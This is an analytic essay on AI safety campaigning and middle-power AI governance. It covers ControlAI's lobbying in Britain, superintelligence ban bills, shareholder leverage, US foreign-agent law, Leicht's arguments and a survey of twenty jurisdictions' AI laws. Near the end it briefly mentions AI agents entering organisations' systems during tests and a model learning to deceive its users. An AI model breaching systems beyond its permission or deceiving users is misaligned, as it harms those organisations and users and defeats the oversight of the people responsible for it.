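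About three ControlAI staff members ask for a meeting with a politician, explain the risk and then ask the politician to sign in public. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting signed. Emails from the public mattered much less. ControlAI estimates that the more than 10,000 emails its British subscribers sent brought in five to ten signatures.

The 125 signatories include 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the two houses. Roughly 7 percent of MPs had therefore signed. lgonza compares this with a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law, which won the support of 412 MPs, or 64 percent, and led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. That campaign had 120 to 150 staff, and about 200,000 people wrote letters for it. Zero Hour has signed up 246 parliamentarians for its climate and nature bill since 2020, but the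 bill has not become law.

Companies also have far better access to the ministers who decide what the government will support. Official records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

ControlAI's supporters have made two attempts to change the law.

- In March 2026 a cross-party group led by the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ministers could have ordered data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency. MPs debated new clauses to the bill in June, but there is no sign that they adopted this one.
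- On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Six weeks later, the government tabled its own AI amendment to the cyber bill that Sobel had tried to change in March. The campaign may have made this easier by familiarising MPs with the subject. But the summer's incidents and the dispute over AISI's access also gave the government reasons to act, and no minister appears to have credited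 ControlAI.

In July, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's effort there, defined success as official recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in British AI. Ahmed (2026) quotes her in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* as saying that "this is not just a U.K. issue". Her aims are more modest than the ban in the September bill, and by December the government had still not officially recognized the threat.

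ControlAI also works in other countries. In about nine months, one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers, which led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. Senator Bernie Sanders was expected in September to introduce a ban on superintelligence, though Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to succeed against a Republican majority. None of this work has produced a law.

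Other campaigners have pressured developers directly. PauseAI UK (2026) coordinated the parliamentarians' letter that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and helped organise a parliamentary debate in December 2025. There is no evidence that the letter changed Google's practice. In September 2025 two people went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to ask its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise a conditional halt to frontier development. They ended the strike without getting that promise.

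Campaigners in Britain now have to persuade a government that believes a national law could backfire. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have this power, and the EU already uses a similar one, but no campaign has yet shown ministers how to use it without risking AISI's access.

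### Pension and sovereign funds as shareholders

Foreign funds own large stakes in the listed companies that develop frontier AI, so they can question directors, propose resolutions and vote. In February 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General supported a resolution asking Apple, which is not a frontier developer, to report on its use of AI. The resolution won about 37 percent of the vote, which was high for such a proposal but not enough to pass.

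At several frontier developers, outside investors could be outvoted even if they all voted together. Alphabet's founders hold just over half of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority at Meta. Under Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, ordinary shareholders have almost no control either. Fortune (October 2026) explains the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. A trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

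Large funds have more bargaining power before a company goes public, when it needs their money for data centres. Sovereign funds from Singapore and Qatar, and a Canadian teachers' pension fund, invested in Anthropic in September 2025. They could have asked for safety commitments in return, but none has announced any. If a fund refused to invest, the company could probably find the money elsewhere, since investors have been competing to buy in. A foreign government that asked for a board seat or access to technical information could trigger an American security review.

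Selling shares puts even less pressure on a developer, because another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. There is no public evidence that a foreign shareholder has changed a frontier developer's safety practice.

### What foreigners may do in American politics

Foreigners can take part in most of the American debate about AI, but not in paying for elections.

| Activity | Federal law |
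|---|---|
| Publish research or opinions | Allowed |
| Answer a public consultation by a federal agency | Allowed, including from abroad |
| Advise officials or legislators | Allowed, though paid lobbyists may have to register |
| Work for an American organisation | Allowed, with a visa if the work is in the United States |
| Give or spend money in an election | Prohibited, except for permanent residents |
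| Do political work in the United States for a foreign organisation | Allowed, but often only after registration |

The election ban covers federal, state and local contests. A foreigner may not give to a candidate, pay for an advertisement that urges people to vote for one, or help decide how an American group spends its election money. A foreign employee of an American AI safety organisation must therefore stay out of decisions about its election spending. Federal courts have read the ban as allowing foreigners to pay for advocacy about issues, such as an advertisement that supports testing AI models and mentions no candidate.

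The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who do political work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign principal. Foreign principals include charities and individuals as well as governments. If a London campaign group hired a consultant to lobby Congress, the consultant might have to register with the Justice Department and disclose the payments. The act exempts academic work. It also exempts many lobbyists who register under a separate law, unless they work for a foreign government or party. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison, though in February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only in cases resembling traditional espionage.

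Legal speech can still affect a person's visa. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States, along with four campaigners whose groups work against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, already lived there as a permanent resident and had to ask a court to stop the government from detaining him.

### Whether to move to the United States

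The case for moving to the United States is that most of the important decisions are made there. An employee of an AI company can object to a release before outsiders know about it, and a policy adviser in Sacramento or Washington can see draft bills while legislators are still willing to change them. State politics may offer the best opportunities, since California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier AI while Congress has not. Someone who moves also meets officials and engineers informally, which is hard to do by video call.

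The first reason to stay is that people have more political rights where they are citizens. A Canadian or German who moves to Washington cannot vote there, and usually has to wait at least five years after becoming a permanent resident to apply for citizenship. Until then, their right to stay may depend on an employer or on officials who dislike their work. At home, they can vote, write to a member of parliament who is expected to reply, and file complaints under local law. ControlAI's experience in Canada and Washington also suggests that elected politicians are easier to meet outside the United States.

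Whether to move to the United States depends mainly on the work. A researcher with an offer to test unreleased models at an American developer would gain access that few jobs elsewhere offer. A privacy lawyer in Dublin would lose most of their influence by moving, because the Irish regulator oversees both OpenAI and Meta. Campaigners without a specific American job probably have more influence at home, especially in countries where few others work on frontier AI. They can still publish for American readers, respond to federal consultations and brief Congress on short visits.

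## Whether middle powers should try to shape AI development or prepare for its effects

AI safety campaigners outside the United States have mostly tried to change how American companies build AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that they should stop because this pressure never achieved much, now provokes a backlash in Washington, and damages their credibility with their own governments. Leicht wants them to help middle powers defend themselves against misuse of AI, adopt it well and adapt their economies. The main objection is that some risks depend on decisions developers make when they train a model, and the countries that later receive it cannot undo those decisions.

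### How weak foreign pressure has been

Leicht's main example of weak pressure is the EU's AI Act. He accepts that the safety chapter of its Code of Practice is well made, but he expects developers to escape any rule that becomes burdensome by asking the US administration for help. He also doubts that Europe has gained much more transparency than California's SB 53 provides. He is more dismissive of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for governments to agree on AI prohibitions by the end of 2026, because he thinks the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

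Leicht has been right about the UN so far, since there was no sign of such an agreement by early December. The evidence on the EU is less clear. The EU postponed other parts of the Act but has begun to enforce its rules on frontier models. This does not yet test Leicht's prediction, which is about what happens when enforcement starts to hurt, because the Commission has not fined a developer or ordered a change to a model.

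His list of failed methods leaves out government testing, although OpenAI and Anthropic had already said that AISI's findings led them to strengthen their safeguards. AISI is therefore an exception to the claim that outsiders cannot affect development, but because it relies on cooperation, it does not resolve his doubts about coercion.

Leicht's *Cut Off*, from May 2026, gives another reason to expect less from market pressure. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses scarce computing power. A developer that can sell all its capacity at home therefore gains less from a foreign buyer. Leicht worries that foreigners will lose access, but the same scarcity also weakens the AI Act, because such a developer would lose less by being shut out of Europe. The effect would fade if computing power became plentiful.

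### The backlash in the United States

Leicht thinks rules that rely on a large market work best the first time, when officials can settle the details before politicians notice, citing the GDPR as an example. AI is now too prominent for this, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies. He adds that American safety advocates have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European regulation. He also says that groups have made treaties harder to get by openly describing them as a way to constrain the United States.

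American resistance to foreign oversight is well documented. The United States has threatened Europe with tariffs, and in September the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI. The damage to safety policy inside the United States is much less certain, and Leicht cites no poll, vote or failed bill as evidence of it. Since he wrote, the White House has negotiated safety pledges with the leading developers, and senators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. The summer's incidents with AI agents may have mattered more to American politicians than any association between safety policy and Europe.

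The prominence of the subject has also helped the campaigners in some ways. In September, leaders or foreign ministers from about 20 countries called for mandatory testing, which would have been unlikely when only technical officials followed the subject. The Paris Call in November was weaker on testing, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

### Credibility at home

Leicht objects to countries using their limited influence over Washington to seek rules whose benefits the whole world would share. He says safety groups have also hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models, partly because they did not want another competitor in the AI race. This makes governments less willing to listen to these groups about cyber defence or national AI strategy. Campaigns aimed at developers also take staff and money that could go to work on those issues.

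The June export order led European politicians to emphasize the national interest more. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders joined calls for AI sovereignty. Britain's rejection of a compulsory testing law in December also fits Leicht's argument, because ministers put access to American models first.

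But countries' national interests overlap with influencing AI development abroad more than he allowed. In January he wrote that nobody had made much progress in persuading smaller countries to treat extinction risk from AI as their main national priority. By autumn the leaders of Norway and Finland were campaigning for control of frontier models, and the head of MI6 soon asked developers to accept independent tests. None of them called extinction risk their country's first priority, but they treated the way foreign companies develop AI as a national concern.

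Funding has started to change too, and Leicht's complaint that big funders were neglecting national strategy is now a little less true. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million in grants, mostly of $100,000 to $2 million each, with applications due in October. It covers work on building middle powers' leverage and on using it to make AI safer, though applicants for the two kinds of work still compete for the same money.

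### What Leicht and Ball propose

Leicht set out a positive programme in *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026), written with Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI. They argue that middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier AI but can compete, and even lead, in adapting it to their governments and economies. The paper organises this work around four questions.

- *Access.* What contracts, technology and institutions would guarantee a lasting supply of imported frontier AI?
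- *Public institutions.* How should a government change so that it can use AI well?
- *Bottlenecks.* What could the country supply that an AI-driven economy would find hard to get elsewhere?
- *Redistribution.* How can it support its citizens if income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI?

The last question is the hardest for a country without a frontier developer. Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that American voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money. A country that imports AI may lose jobs without gaining that tax revenue, even if the AI is perfectly safe.

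Leicht has since suggested some answers. To secure access, he wants governments to offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier models. If a company broke the contract, it could be left with an expensive building and no power. If Washington cut off access, the company would have a financial reason to lobby against the decision. In an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), he also urges governments to screen foreign takeovers of manufacturers. He expects these businesses to become more valuable because a drug designed by AI, for example, still needs clinical trials and a factory. He would pay for the transition through corporate income tax rather than a tax on AI use, which would discourage adoption. He admits he has no clean solution to the loss of tax revenue as income moves away from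 workers.

The June order showed a serious weakness in the plan for access, because a contract with a foreign government would not have allowed Anthropic to disobey American law. Lobbying might have shortened the interruption but could hardly have prevented it. Leicht (2026) concluded in *The Moonshot*, written that weekend, that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI" while such an administration controlled it.

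He then estimated that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model. More than half would go on roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, though he warned that his chip and data-centre figures could be off by a lot. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimated that the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips in October 2025. The project would need nearly forty times as many chips, each of them more powerful. Most would have to come from an American company, so Leicht thinks the members might need to threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines or South Korean memory to get them. He doubts the project will happen.

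The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) criticizes the importing strategy in *‘Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objecting to the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms for access to the latest American models. Leicht has more recently argued that Europe's factories have the data and expertise to make good use of those models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying European industry to American developers would make it more dependent. The need for the latest models depends on the task. A factory may do well with an open-weight model that is several months behind, but a bank may not if its attackers are using a newer one.

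### Risks settled during training

Schwab and colleagues give an example of a risk that the receiving country cannot fully manage. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, but people can generate the images wherever the model is available. A country can prosecute those people, but it cannot remove the ability from a model that a foreign company controls. Schwab and colleagues conclude that duties on people who use AI cannot easily replace duties on those who develop it.

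Leicht proposes making societies harder to harm. He thinks dangerous abilities will spread whatever middle powers do, and that Europe's rearmament gives governments a reason to pay for defensive technology. Such defenses should work fairly well against some threats. For example, a hospital can repair its software before criminals attack it, and a laboratory supplier can screen orders for material usable in a biological weapon.

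Preparation works less well when the model itself is the problem. Better security might have protected the organisations whose systems AI agents entered during the summer's tests, but only the developers and testers could have contained the agents. A foreign hospital also cannot retrain a model that has learned to deceive its users. Leicht could accept all this and still disagree with his critics, because Canada or Kenya may be unable to reduce a risk at its source even when that risk is very important.

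### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues studied how far middle powers have tried to govern general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the official texts of 19 national jurisdictions and the EU. They recorded every relevant provision in four areas, along with whom it applied to and whether it was binding. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing, which most surveys of AI law leave out.

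The search found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals. Only 85 of these, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas according to the paper's abstract, or fifteen according to its conclusion.

| Area | Usual approach | Main gap |
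|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Authorities or developers identify the risks | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Organisations test their own models or systems | Only 6 of 136 provisions are binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Rules ban particular uses | Only 24 of 127 prohibitions concern what a system is able to do |
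| Reporting serious incidents | Someone informs an authority after harm occurs | Only 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a penalty |

South Korea seems to be an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The paper's detailed findings list Article 30 of Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that covers model developers. Korea also has a computing threshold for its most powerful models, set at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must meet two further conditions. A developer could therefore train a model that falls in the EU's strictest group but not in Korea's.

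Some of this supports Leicht. Most of the provisions concern how banks, online platforms and public agencies use AI, and Schwab and colleagues say these jurisdictions have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends". Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in its laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would go much further, but none had passed. One would expect this pattern if governments find foreign developers hard to regulate.

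But rules on using AI are only part of Leicht's programme. The study did not measure spending on cyber defence, access to computing power or help for displaced workers. A country could have many rules on how banks use AI and still be badly prepared for a wave of AI-assisted attacks.

Other findings support Leicht's critics by showing that middle powers have legal options they have not used. Eleven jurisdictions have a body whose job is to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Parliaments elsewhere could give their testers that power without an international agreement. The study cannot show whether Washington would let middle powers use these options without retaliating, which is Leicht's main doubt.

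The count also measured the content of laws rather than their effects. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may have more control than its lack of binding AI law suggests. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it. Binding laws can also go unenforced. The count ended three days before the AI Office gained its powers over developers, so it contains no evidence about whether European enforcement works.

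The researchers chose jurisdictions to cover a range of regions, not at random, so the 22 percent does not describe middle powers in general. They based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete than it might under another scheme. They also left out court decisions and companies' voluntary promises.

### Whether middle powers have unused weight

Some of Leicht's critics think middle powers have failed because they acted separately. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht's plan for an allied model, the blogger guywj accepts that ASML has brought the Netherlands more American pressure than influence. But guywj says nobody has seriously tried to combine Dutch lithography with South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. A coalition that combined them could bargain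 for access to American models. Forming the coalition would be the hard part of both this plan and the $500 billion project, so guywj would try this cheaper plan first.

That order makes sense, but it does not make the coalition more likely to hold. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to prefer their own deals with Washington, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. This year's joint statements show that many of these governments can agree on aims, but none has risked its chip exports or security guarantees for the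 others.

A successful coalition might also do little for safety. The coalition guywj describes would bargain for access, and its members might drop a demand for testing if Washington offered them better access.

Middle powers can also contribute without making threats. The forum post *Middle powers in AI governance* suggests that they fund work that benefits everyone but that no single country or company has taken on, such as collecting data on AI incidents, auditing systems and monitoring developers from outside. This would cost little compared with a frontier model, and Washington would have less reason to object.

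### When preparation also brings influence

Anthonio Oladimeji, commenting from Nigeria on Leicht's argument in an online forum, writes that helping one's own country and influencing others "compound each other", so people need not choose between them. A Nigerian official who understands how people misuse AI, for example, can both protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations.

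AISI's tests already inform Britain's defences and developers' safeguards. Incident reporting could also serve both purposes. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from several developers, so a fault that appears in many models might go unnoticed. They cite a proposal for countries to record serious incidents using the categories in the EU's Code of Practice and share the records with the AI Office. Kenya, for example, could use such records to protect its hospitals. If the records revealed a fault in an American model sold in Europe, the AI Office could question the developer, which Kenya has no power to do.

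Forethought proposes a more ambitious combination. Middle powers would first preserve as much economic and military strength as they could, then use it to insist that any superintelligent AI refuse to help the United States or China strip other countries of their power. This demand concerns how developers build AI, but it plainly serves middle powers' own interests, so Leicht's objection to altruistic campaigns would not apply. Middle powers would still need a way to check that developers had complied, and even AISI currently sees unreleased models only with permission.

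Preparing for AI's effects can also weaken a government's influence over its development. A government that depends on a developer for cheap access, or has given it electricity and land for a data centre, has a reason not to fine it.

Leicht leaves middle powers a "door back" to shaping development once they are strong enough to matter, so he and the critics disagree partly about timing. Data centres, new industries and defence programmes take years to build, while developers release stronger models every few months. If the most important decisions about training come soon, a country that waits until it is strong will miss them. Testing and incident reporting need much less money and can start earlier, so they are good choices for a government that does not know how much time it has.
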